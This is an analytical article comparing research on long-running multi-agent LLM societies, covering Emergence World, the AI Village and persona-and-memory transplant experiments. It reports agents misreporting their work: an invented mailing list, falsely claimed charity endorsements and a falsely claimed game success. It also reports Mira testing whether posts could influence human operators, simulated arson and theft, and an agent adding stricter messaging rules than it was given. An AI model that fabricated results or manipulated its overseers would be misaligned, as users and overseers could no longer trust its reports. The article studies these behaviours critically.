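According to ThePrint, Mira and Flora called each other "romantic partners" and then became disturbed by the town's broken governance. Both turned to arson. Flora set fire to three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12. Akkil and colleagues give Flora's total as 56 in one place and 28 in another, while their table lists 55 arsons for all ten agents. Mira eventually cast the decisive vote for its own removal, writing in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company called this the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to terminate itself. Verdict reports that Mira also voted to remove Flora.

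The harness supplied much of the material for this story. It had a label for romance, and the prompt encouraged agents to hug, kiss and flirt. The arson tool's description included revenge and chaos, and the town hall could vote to remove agents. Nobody specified that these two agents would become a couple, or that one would vote for its own removal. But once the label and the fires were in their contexts, what followed resembled a familiar story. Avaz compares the pair to Bonnie and Clyde, whose story is presumably in the training data.

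The Gemini town offers a rough comparison, since its Mira had the same role and model but was never removed. The role and model together therefore did not guarantee this ending. The difference could come from the other agents, Mira's stored memories or chance, and one published run of each world is not enough to separate these explanations. The diary entry does not show why Mira voted as it did either, for the same reason that Paul's comments on its own lapse could not explain what had gone wrong.

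The company also reports that Mira began testing whether billboard posts could influence the human operators, and says nobody explicitly programmed this. But Mira's role was to run social experiments on other agents and spread "strategic information", so extending this to humans was new, though not a large departure.

### Do agents take on their neighbours' norms?

In the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues found that agents sometimes behaved differently from agents on the same model in a town of their own. They call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They measured violations as a share of all actions:

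| Model | In its own town | In the mixed world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The large fall in Grok's rate is the best evidence for this claim. But the rate covers all ten roles in the Grok town and only three in the mixed world (Genome, Anvil and Blackbox). Anchor and Flora, whose fights and thefts started much of the trouble in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed world. A fairer test would compare Genome, Anvil and Blackbox with their counterparts in the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues say they are releasing the logs, which should make this possible.

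Less provocation could also explain much of the fall. In the Grok town, one punch often led to another. A Grok agent had nine Grok neighbours there but only two in the mixed world. If its violations were all reactions to other Grok agents, and rose in proportion to their number, the rate would drop to

4.6% × 2/9 ≈ 1.0%

without any agent adopting a new norm. The observed rate was lower still, but nine of the ten violations behind it came from Blackbox alone, so the exact figure means little. The behaviour would still depend on the population, as Akkil and colleagues argue. But an agent that isn't provoked has not necessarily become more law-abiding.

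The evidence that Claude agents picked up bad habits is much weaker. The company says that "Claude-based agents" adopted intimidation and theft, but only one of the two did. Lovely, the community anchor, committed no violations. Kade committed three, all on day 10 and all against Flora, who had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade sent Flora a threat ("You burned my home twice. You burned the Library twice.") and then stole from Flora twice. Only the thefts count as crimes under Akkil and colleagues' definition, which excludes intimidation.

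These three violations are the entire basis for Claude's rise to 0.04%, since the two agents took 8,168 actions between them. Kade took 4,122 of these, compared with 1,826 in the Claude town. If the three violations had fallen at random among all of Kade's actions in the two worlds, the chance that all of them would land in the mixed world is

(4,122 / 5,948)³ ≈ 0.33

A result that would happen by chance a third of the time is weak evidence of drift. Even if the difference is real, Kade may have retaliated against an arsonist without having learned anything from its neighbours. It might have reacted the same way in the Claude town if somebody had burned its home there. The platform can simulate a single rogue agent, so the team could test this by adding one arsonist to an otherwise peaceful Claude town.

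The explanation is also too flexible. Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok agents' improvement to the "low-violation majority" around them, but praise the Claude agents for continuing their research amid a "high-violation majority" in the same town. The first description is more accurate by number of agents, because Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations in the breakdown. If norms spread from the majority, the Claude agents should have stayed peaceful, and they did, with one brief exception.

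Akkil and colleagues also claim that violation rates depend on the model, not the role. Their example is Kade, whose rate was 0.07% on Claude and 3.6% on Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed world and the Grok figure from the Grok town, so both the model and the neighbours differed. They report that living in the mixed world cut the rate of Grok agents to about a tenth, so a Grok version of Kade might have behaved much better there too.

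In the mixed world, three agents on the same Gemini model had rates of 7.8% (Flora), 3.1% (Mira) and 0.6% (Anchor). Something besides the model must have mattered, possibly their roles, relationships or memories, which all varied together. Running the mixed world several times while rotating the four models among the ten roles would help separate the effects of role and model.

### What the comparison leaves out

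The gap between zero crimes and 683 is convincing evidence that the same starting texts lead to very different societies on different models, especially since the team reports that each configuration gave the same general outcome whenever they ran it. Smaller differences may be due to chance, because the team published figures from only one representative run per world. The study also can't measure how persona and memory interact, because the team never deliberately varied either.

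The towns also had small differences besides the model. Each prompt included the line "Your brain is powered by", followed by the model's name. An agent told that it runs on Grok may draw on descriptions of Grok in its training data. Deleting the line, or giving some agents the wrong model name, would test whether this matters. Each model also used its maker's default temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and its default context window, so some agents may have had more of the conversation available than others. The Grok town used a version of the model that does not reason before answering.

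Akkil and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They chose cheaper models because of the cost of running ten agents for 15 days, and warn that the makers' best models might behave differently. They make no statistical claims about which model is best and ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. This caution is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. They list the effect of the population on an agent's alignment among their findings, and even write, in defining the crime measure, that a high count under identical rules indicates a tendency that comes from the model.

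The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that "no amount of model-level guardrails" would keep such systems predictable over time. He called for formal verification, in which software outside the model checks an action against precise rules before allowing it. Emergence AI builds autonomous agents and the software that coordinates them for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how safe companies think such systems are. Still, a check of this kind could have blocked every arson in the study. It would have done much less about the Claude town's false claims of poverty, because making them took only an ordinary message.

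The long time horizon, which Emergence AI emphasises most, explains less than the company's representatives suggest. According to the Romanian report, Nitta says that the original safety instructions get lost in background noise over long chains of decisions. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers say the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But the harness restated the bans on violence and theft in every system prompt, and Blackbox threw the first punch in the Grok town within hours of the start. Time may have mattered more for Kade, who had no violations before day 10, and for the lies in the Claude town.

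Nitta also said, according to Avaz, that the results are not a direct forecast of the real world. In July 2026, Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) reported that a second season was under way. Akkil and colleagues' published plans for it include more capable models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and a reasoning version of Grok, and another mixed world. This would address the objection about cheap models, but the model is again the variable in these plans.

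## The AI Village: shared goals and memory files over many months

The AI Village has run every weekday since April 2025, and its agents keep their memories from one goal to the next. Emergence World, by comparison, gave every agent a written role and stopped after 15 days. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the Village and lets anyone watch the agents or read their logs. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster.

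Almost every agent runs on a different model. Each has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account, and they all share a group chat. The project began with four agents working two hours a day. By the end of 2025, it had 11 agents working four hours a day, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The project's August 2026 post, *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, reports 27 agents. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports an eight-hour working day.

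### What the agents read

In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith lists what goes into an agent's context, in order: the team's description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's memory, recent chat messages, and the agent's latest actions and thoughts. The team announces each goal in the chat, usually on a Monday, and repeats it in the system prompt.

After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to note whatever it wants to keep, adds the note to the agent's memory file, and starts a new session. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, points out that condensing can drop the doubts attached to a statement and keep only the conclusion. An agent can query a search tool that covers the Village's history, but it first has to realise that it needs to check something.

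None of this assigns the agents a character. Kozobarich writes that the prompt tells an agent who it is, which may mean little more than the model's name. Gemini agents get two extra reminders, but these are about clicking and tool calls. So the agents seem to start from their default assistant character.

The agents' memories can later serve partly as personas. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that by November 2026 that agent's memory file introduced it as "a writer who has transitioned into an engineering role". A memory file can also conflict with an agent's goal. Luna, an agent on a version of GPT-5.6, had the goal of reaching out to other AI agents but filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone. The project's prompts did restrict outreach, but Luna's own rules were stricter.

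### Ninety-three people who did not exist

In May 2025, the agents began organising an event for 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* quotes its plan to collect contacts from several groups, including "my personal alumni Slack", which o3 did not have.

o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, when o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. This probably made it look as though real data had gone missing. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list, while people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk.

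AI Digest's log, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, mentions the list on day 63 (3 June). Ten days later, Binksmith told the agents that their sign-up form had not lost any responses. He thought that one of them had hallucinated the loss and that "you all recorded it to your memory". The log presents his message as part of the same episode as the list. His message is good evidence that a false statement reached several memory files and kept the agents busy, although the log does not include the memory entries.

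The invented contact list seems to have come mainly from the model. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that o3 also made up a placeholder name and password when it started with a fresh memory and had to open a Twitter account. The goal gave the agents a reason to want a contact list, and the other agents accepted o3's claim about it. Their memories then helped the claim survive the corrections. AI Village suspects that the search for a venue would have gone better with one of the Claude agents in charge, but nobody reran the event to test this.

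### A rejection stored beside an endorsement

The published record of Claude Opus 4.1's false memory is more complete. In October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Heifer International turned them down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also said that Heifer had "validated" the tool and called this "social proof".

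Tekofsky found the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim in separate notes in Opus 4.1's memory file, which the harness includes in every prompt. Over dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 turned these notes into the statement that Heifer had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally".

Tekofsky calls this doublethink. The purpose of the emails may also have mattered, since an endorsement is more useful than a rejection for promoting a tool. The agents' next goal, promoting a daily puzzle game in November, provides a rough comparison because there was no false report from Sonnet 4.5 to repeat. Most of the Claude agents began accurately but were embellishing after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1, for example, wrote that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up.

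The agents therefore did not need the false note to claim false endorsements, though it seems to have determined whose endorsement they claimed. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed truthful, but it sent only seven emails, and some of the Claude agents may have been accurate for about as long.

### The first day of a games competition

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 joined on 18 August 2025, the day the agents received the goal of completing as many games as possible in a week. Opus 4.1 soon announced, "I successfully played Mahjongg Solitaire on CrazyGames!" and reported good progress in matching pairs. According to Tekofsky, it never matched a pair. Hindustan Times describes Opus 4.1 as claiming to have won, but in the message the newspaper quotes, it claims only to have made progress. In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith counted no wins among the seven agents.

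Opus 4.1 made its claim on its first day, so months of accumulated memories can't explain it. The model and the goal look like the main causes, because the competition rewarded favourable reports and the older Claude Opus 4 had similarly claimed to complete more than 50 benchmark tests after doing only a fraction of them. The available logs do not show whether Opus 4.1 stored its claim and acted on it later.

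The claim did last in AI Digest's timeline, where a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 names Opus 4.1 as the likely winner for "finishing Mahjongg Solitaire". A model that summarises an agent's messages without checking the game can add a false report to the project's history.

GPT-5 started a shared scoreboard that same day, according to AI Digest's log of the competition. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-5 formatted the header rows without adding useful data. This also looks like a habit of the model family, because o3 had often abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets. But o3 was in the same group chat and spent the week searching for a spreadsheet, so GPT-5 may have been joining in with what o3 was doing. A scoreboard was also compatible with the goal, since a competition requires scorekeeping.

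### Gemini's misclicks and its adversary

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in a merchandise-selling competition that began on 26 June 2025, because it kept misclicking. Tekofsky reports that it recorded these failures in its memory as system errors and came to expect the next misclick to be a system error too. It published a plea for help, saying that its machine was in "advanced, cascading failure" and that it was "completely isolated", although it was still in a group chat with the other agents.

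On day 252, in December, Binksmith told the agents that most of their supposed bugs were user error. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded the correction in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation" and attributed the bugs it had catalogued to its own mistakes. About six months later, it was writing a manifesto about an adversary operating through its computer.

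On 22 June 2026, AI Digest gave all the other agents the goal of helping Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* records that the agents got Gemini to test its connection and simulate installing software. Both tests succeeded, and Gemini formally retracted its theory. This took nine minutes according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, which also found the correction still in Gemini's memory a week later. The November page says the retraction "didn't hold for long", although a model wrote that summary.

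Correcting Gemini's memory evidently wasn't enough to stop it from blaming its errors on something else. It continued to misclick, so it kept encountering apparent faults while its memory contained notes that earlier ones had been its own mistakes. After the June intervention, AI Village observed that Gemini blamed bugs instead of an adversary. The model probably made the errors and drew on its memory to explain them. The computer may also have contributed, since the team had repaired it during the first crisis.

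The same explanation also spread through the chat. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents stop attempting tasks after reading the Gemini agents' bug reports. Gemini 3 Pro asked a human to reproduce the bugs. When the human couldn't, the agent recorded in memory that it had disproved them itself, and left out Binksmith's correction. Its claim to have disproved the bugs is another false statement in a memory file, but Kozobarich and Horwitz do not report the agent acting on it later.

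### Runs with something removed

Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would also start blaming system bugs, and leaves the question open. The closest thing to a comparison with and without memory is the test in which o3 invented account details, which shows that o3 can make things up without a long history. But Tekofsky gives no counts and no matching result for o3 with its usual memory, so the test cannot show how much the memory adds.

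In AI Digest's original games competition, agents announced which games were going well and others copied them, scoring more than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the competition without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found. AI Digest has also given a few Village goals to single agents, and one agent was usually about as effective as the whole group.

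Another comparison is between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one in the normal harness and one in a harness based on Claude Code. Binksmith noticed no major difference in capability over four months, but their places in the group may differ. In AI Digest's figures, the copy in the normal harness gives other agents 0.3 more instructions an hour than it receives, while the other receives 0.2 more than it gives. The copies also have different memories, so either the memory or the harness could explain this difference.

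### A field site

Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site, and Tekofsky calls it "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Even so, Opus 4.1's emails are enough to show that a correct note in memory doesn't always protect an agent from a false one beside it. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to design an experiment about a phantom mailing list. The Village also ran long enough to record Gemini's return to its old theory, which took months, whereas Fraile Navarro's test of how conversation could replace Paul's persona covered only the next turn.

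The Village's agents also interact with real people and organisations. Tekofsky could check the agents' claims against Heifer's replies, which would have been harder with an imaginary charity. But this contact also makes the agents' mistakes more harmful. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and a few dozen reached real people, so agents now need the team's approval before sending such messages.

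Memorable episodes are weak evidence of how often such episodes happen, but the project did make one systematic count. It reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about 0.06%, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. This rate is uncertain because an agent can state a falsehood without mentioning any intention to do so, and because Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model writes the Gemini models' summaries and changes their tone.

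Causes are even harder to identify. Apart from Opus 4.5, which has two copies, each model has one instance with one memory file, so a difference in behaviour between two models could come from the models themselves or from their histories. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's suspicions could come from a tendency it shares with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from months of reading the older agent's complaints.

Comparing periods has similar problems. Tekofsky reports that agents in late 2025 were generally more truthful than those from the spring, and this may well reflect better models. But the team had also closed the chat to the public, doubled the working hours, changed the goals and removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. Without o3 or a party to organise, the agents were less likely to search for an imaginary guest list, even if the other models had not improved.

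*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports a conclusion that despair pushed Gemini 2.5 Pro into misalignment. One agent's history can suggest that explanation, but it cannot rule out the model's habits or the contents of its memory file as causes.

AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts, which should help establish when each false statement first appeared and who repeated it. Its *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the data. Measuring the effect of Gemini's memory would require new runs. The team could give several copies of Gemini the memory file from before the June intervention, give others an empty file, and have all of them set up the same online shop. If the copies with empty files also began reporting a hostile adversary, the old notes would matter less than they seem to.

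## Fifty agents, ten runs: exchanging personas and memories

To measure what a memory file does to an agent, researchers need repeated runs and a way to exchange the file. Alisch and colleagues ran a society of fifty agents ten times from the same starting point. They also gave some agents another agent's persona or memory and tested how this changed their behaviour.

### A world with no goal

All fifty agents run on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. Each has a fixed persona from Nemotron-Personas, a collection of fictional people designed to resemble the US population, and starts with an empty memory.

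The agents communicate on three platforms: a public feed, private messages and group chats. Nobody gives them a task. An agent wakes when it receives a notification or after 30 minutes without activity. It can then read, reply, post, write to its memory or stop.

At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the harness saved a complete copy of every agent, including its persona, memory and conversation. The team questioned these copies outside the world, so the questions could not enter a live agent's memory and change what it did next.

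All ten runs began with the same personas, platforms and schedules. The team did not fix random seeds, so the runs differed only in what the model sampled and the resulting timing of turns.

### Which pairs form again

In every run, agents contacted many others at first and later stopped contacting most of them. Two agents count as in contact during an hour if one of them messages the other, mentions it or reads something it wrote. Alisch and colleagues call two agents a sustained dyad, or lasting pair, once they have been in contact for seven hours in a row. Because reading counts as contact, some lasting pairs may consist of one agent that writes and another that only reads what it wrote.

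Each hour, 57% of the pairs that had not yet reached seven hours fell silent and 4.2% became lasting pairs. Silent pairs had only a 1.4% chance per hour of resuming. Even lasting pairs had only an 81% chance of continuing for another hour, which at a constant rate means about five more hours on average.

An average run produced 81 lasting pairs out of a possible 1,225. Across the ten runs, 544 different pairs formed, 370 of them only once. About 37 of the 81 pairs in an average run therefore appeared in none of the other nine. Much of who got on with whom in a single run was accidental, and someone who saw only that run could not tell which pairs would not recur. We also can't tell whether Mira and Flora's romance would recur, because Akkil and colleagues published only one run per town.

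An earlier project, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), ran a simulated technology forum thirty times with different random seeds. It argues that early chance events can change how a simulation develops, so researchers should report the variation between runs instead of only the average.

Some pairs did recur, but this could happen simply because a few very sociable agents often end up together, whoever they are. Alisch and colleagues therefore compared the results with a null model that preserves each agent's number of partners. Suppose Leonard is paired with Mary, and Jacquelynn with Lakesha. The null model might swap their partners, pairing Leonard with Lakesha and Jacquelynn with Mary. Everyone still has one partner, but who that partner is is now random. The researchers shuffled each run's pairs this way 400 times.

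| Pairs that formed in at least | Observed | Expected if all pairs were equally likely | Expected with each agent's number of partners preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 runs | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 runs | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 runs | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 runs | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs formed in four or more runs, nearly twice as many as the agents' sociability would explain (p < 0.0025). Assuming that all pairs were equally likely to form would have made the effect look more than three times as large. The result also holds if the minimum contact for a lasting pair is set anywhere from five to ten hours, but not if it is set at four.

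So the regularity is real but small. About eleven more pairs recur than expected, and all 23 recurring pairs together account for only about ten of the 81 pairs in an average run.

The agents' memories were empty at the start, so whatever favoured these pairs must have been in the starting conditions. The personas are the obvious candidate, but the schedule was also the same in every run and might have helped certain agents meet early. Shuffling the personas among the fifty places in the schedule would distinguish between these explanations.

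### The first two hours of contact

Agents with similar answers to personality questionnaires were no more likely to pair up, and similarity between their persona texts had only a weak effect. Personas could still affect pairing in other ways, for example by giving one agent a problem and another the background to discuss it.

The emotions and traits the agents expressed when they first met were more informative. Alisch and colleagues passed each message through separate models and measured those models' activations along 11 directions for emotions and 241 for traits, partly using the method behind the Assistant Axis. The scores therefore describe how other models represent the text, not what was happening inside the agents' own model.

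For each agent, the team subtracted the average scores of all agents at the time, then calculated how closely the two agents' profiles pointed in the same direction. Suppose, with invented figures and only two emotions, that one agent is 2 units more loving and 1 unit less nervous than average, while the other is 1.5 units more loving and 0.5 less nervous. Their alignment is

(2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5) / (√5 × √2.5) ≈ 0.99

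where 1 is the maximum. The team also measured how far both agents were from the average.

The base rate at which pairs became lasting pairs was 4.2% an hour. Pairs that were both aligned and unusual in their first two hours did so at 1.24 times the base rate when judged by emotions, and 1.30 times when judged by traits. For some misaligned pairs, the rate was only 0.69 and 0.59 times the base rate.

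These differences are modest, and a simpler measure predicts the outcome better. Alisch and colleagues trained statistical models on nine runs and tested them on the tenth. They scored each model by how often it ranked a pair that would last above one that would not, so guessing would score 0.50. A model that used expression at first contact scored 0.65. A model that used how much the two agents talked in those first hours, whether both took part and how active they had been before scored 0.75. Adding expression to that model raised its score by only 0.001.

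Similar expression may therefore predict lasting pairs mainly because it accompanies a lively first conversation, since two agents that exchange many messages on one subject will probably start to sound alike. The data cannot show whether sounding alike helps keep them talking.

### The same world with other models

Most properties of the society as a whole were similar from run to run. Of 37 measures, 32 met the team's criterion for stability, which requires the standard deviation across runs to be less than 71% of the average. This is generous, because an average of ten contacts per agent with a standard deviation of seven would pass. But half of the 31 stable measures the team plotted varied by 17% or less. The five unstable measures, such as the preference for agents from the same region, had averages close to zero, so almost any variation was large by comparison.

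Changing the model or the personas made much more difference. Out of a possible 49 lasting partners, agents in the original world had 3.2 each, compared with 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the original model but personas from a different bank, Twin-2K-500, the number was 13. So a society without an assigned goal does not always narrow to a few pairs. Alisch and colleagues also expect a shared task to produce broader networks, since it would give agents reasons to stay in touch with partners they would otherwise drop.

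Llama 4 Scout agents formed a few selective pairs, averaging 2.6 partners each, so the team ran that world ten times too. Eleven pairs formed in three or more runs, fewer than the 21.4 expected under the null model. None formed in four or more. If the effect had been as strong as in the original world, about 3.7 such pairs would have been expected, and the chance of finding none would have been about 2%. Particular pairs have therefore been shown to recur with only one combination of model and personas.

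These extra runs also showed how a single run can mislead. In the first Llama 4 Scout world, pairs with aligned and unusual emotions became lasting pairs at 1.39 times the base rate, a larger effect than in the original society. Over ten worlds, the average was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

### Exchanging personas and memories

For the transplants, Alisch and colleagues ran a separate world with a fifty-first agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. At a series of checkpoints, they swapped the memories of saved copies of this agent and an ordinary one, but kept each copy's persona. They skipped the first checkpoint, when the memories were still empty. Every copy then completed 40 tasks, from which the team calculated 105 personality measures.

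They scored each copy by its distance from the centre of the ordinary population. A score of 0 is the centre, and 1 is the farthest point the unmodified authoritarian agent reached. They later repeated the exchange with nineteen more ordinary agents, always using the same authoritarian agent.

| Persona | Memory | Original pair | Average of twenty pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.187 |
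| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.66 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | about 0.88 | 0.898 |

The top row is an average for the ordinary population. Alisch and colleagues report that, across the twenty pairs, each transplant moved the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. The memory transplant covers 59% of the distance from 0.187 to 0.898, and the persona transplant covers 53%.

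The memory transplant had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.02), but the difference is small and may be specific to this donor, since all 20 pairs used the same one. The experiment gives good evidence that changing either the persona or the memories alone can change an agent's answers a great deal, but much weaker evidence that memories generally matter more than personas.

The ordinary memories seem to have varied more in their effect than the ordinary personas did. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.075 across twenty different ordinary memories combined with one authoritarian persona, compared with 0.043 across twenty different ordinary personas combined with one authoritarian memory.

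### Why the distances need not add

Alisch and colleagues do not calculate the interaction effect, but it follows from the table by the formula used for the reading club. For the original pair it is

0.88 − 0.66 − 0.64 + 0.18 = −0.24

and for the twenty pairs

0.898 − 0.604 − 0.567 + 0.187 = −0.086

Both figures are negative, so on this measure persona and memory together moved the agent slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

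Concluding much from the exact size of the overlap would be risky, because distances in different directions don't simply add up. If a new persona moves an agent 3 miles east of the centre and a new memory moves it 4 miles north, the agent ends up 5 miles away, not 7. The interaction calculated from the distances would be 5 − 3 − 4 + 0 = −2, even though each text moved the agent exactly as far as it would have alone. There may also be a limit to how authoritarian an agent can appear on a questionnaire, which would leave the second text less room to change the score.

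Distance from the centre also doesn't measure closeness to the donor, since an agent could move 0.6 away from the ordinary population in some other direction. This is less worrying because the altered agents fell between the two groups when the team plotted the results in two dimensions. It would be better to measure each agent's movement along the line from recipient to donor. Unlike distances from the centre, these movements can be added, so the interaction could be calculated from them.

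The memory transplant may also carry over part of the donor's persona, which was in the context when the authoritarian agent wrote its notes. To test this, another model could rewrite the notes as a neutral list of events before the transplant. If the recipient then moved only 20% of the way towards the donor's behaviour, most of the effect would come from how the donor wrote about its experiences. If it still moved 60%, the experiences themselves would matter more.

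### Transplants into a running world

An agent's answers to a set of tasks might not predict how it behaves around other agents, so Alisch and colleagues also restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state. They ran it for another 24 hours, once with no changes and once after giving one of the two agents the other's memory and conversation history.

| Persona | Memory and conversation | Actions in 24 hours | Items read |
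|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 | 9 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 |

The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the original world ended, so doing nothing was normal for it by then. An ordinary agent with the same memory and conversation also did nothing for 24 hours. The text it wrote before ending its turns resembled the authoritarian agent's on all 45 occasions.

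Alisch and colleagues conclude that live behaviour followed the transplanted memory and conversation, whatever the persona. The top two rows fit this well. The bottom two don't, because the agents had the same memory and conversation but took 4 actions with one persona and 49 with the other. Counting from the silent agent, the interaction is

49 − 0 − 4 + 0 = 45 actions

Almost all of the ordinary agent's activity therefore required both its persona and its history. This result has the opposite sign to the questionnaire result and is much closer to what people usually mean when they say components combined. But it comes from one pair of agents and one 24-hour period per condition. The scale also has a floor, since an agent that is already silent cannot do less.

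To study agents that were still active, the team exchanged the memories and conversations of two ordinary agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Leonard's lasting partner was Mary, and Jacquelynn's was Lakesha. With Leonard's memory and conversation, the agent with Jacquelynn's persona sent 1,148 messages to other agents, 10% to Lakesha and 37% to Leonard's former partners. Without the exchange, it had sent 53, all to Lakesha.

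Mary sent 574 messages to Leonard's account when nothing was exchanged. After the exchange, it sent none to that account and 30 to Jacquelynn's, which now held Leonard's memory. The agent in Leonard's account still wrote to Mary 272 times, because the exchange had not moved the list of follows and the account still followed Mary on the public feed. Part of a relationship between agents is evidently in the platform, outside both persona and memory.

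Alisch and colleagues also exchanged the two agents' personas while leaving their memories and conversations in place. They scored each of the six altered agents 0 if it behaved as it would have without the exchange and 1 if it behaved like its donor, then averaged the scores.

| Measure | Memory and conversation exchanged (4 agents) | Persona exchanged (2 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
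| Number of items read | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the text before each action | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |

Both kinds of exchange changed how much the agents did, but only exchanging memory and conversation changed how they did it. The averages are rough because there were so few agents and some scores are missing for the nearly silent pair. One agent's message rate also moved 4.7 times as far as it needed to match its donor's. This was apparently the agent with Jacquelynn's persona and Leonard's history, and it's hard to explain the number of messages it sent as an imitation of Leonard. The persona and history might have jointly caused it, or it might have been an accident that wouldn't happen again.

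### Habits carried by a conversation

The live experiments moved memory and conversation history together, so they can't isolate the effect of the memory file. A silent agent's conversation history shows it repeatedly waking up, finding nothing to do and stopping. A model that reads this history may well continue the pattern without consulting its memory.

There is good evidence that a conversation can carry habits in this way. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of related tasks, such as buying compatible products, and another finish it using the first model's history. They scored the second model's habits on the same scale from 0 to 1, and nothing in the comparison depended on a persona.

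In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned its budget and checked its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. When it inherited the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as that model. The smaller model picked up better habits from the larger one, and its performance also improved, without being told to work differently.

A history written by a weaker model might hurt performance only because it contains more mistakes. Choi and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

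Replacing each earlier session with a summary greatly reduced the transfer of habits. Across three kinds of task, the large model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the small model's full history and 29.9% with summaries of it. Memory files are closer to summaries than to full conversations, so they may transfer fewer habits. In that case, the live transplants would be poor evidence of what memory does by itself. The questionnaire experiment exchanged only the memory file, so its more moderate result is safer to rely on.

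### One model and one donor

All twenty pairs in the questionnaire experiment used the same donor, world and model. Alisch and colleagues regard the single donor as the main untested limitation, and suggest that some donors might have personas that dominate memory, or memories that dominate persona. The donor was an authoritarian, which is an unusual choice because that persona probably affects the agent's opinions on almost everything. If an agent's persona says only that it collects stamps, its notes might reflect very little of that persona.

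The choice of model could matter just as much. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's persona and memory the same and replaced the model. The persona described an assistant that never bends the rules, and the memory recorded three occasions on which it had refused to cut corners under pressure. Over 5,760 runs in twelve regulated fields, the persona and memory made one model follow the rules much more often but had almost no effect on two others. All three models had promised to comply when asked beforehand.

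If the same two texts can strongly affect one model and barely affect another, the 60% figure is a result for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with these agents and may not hold for other models. Relying on questionnaires is also risky, because Kang and colleagues found the difference only in what the agents chose to do.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Alisch and colleagues contrast their result with the claim that persona is the strongest influence on deployed agents' behaviour. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They put thirteen agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum whose members are AI agents, and ran each for about 400 sessions over a week. One agent had the default settings, four had different personas, four ran on different models, and four had different rules about independence and memory.

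| What varied | Average words per post or comment, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Persona | 9.3 to 261.5 |
| Model | 95.6 to 215.9 |
| Independence and memory | 66.2 to 93.2 |

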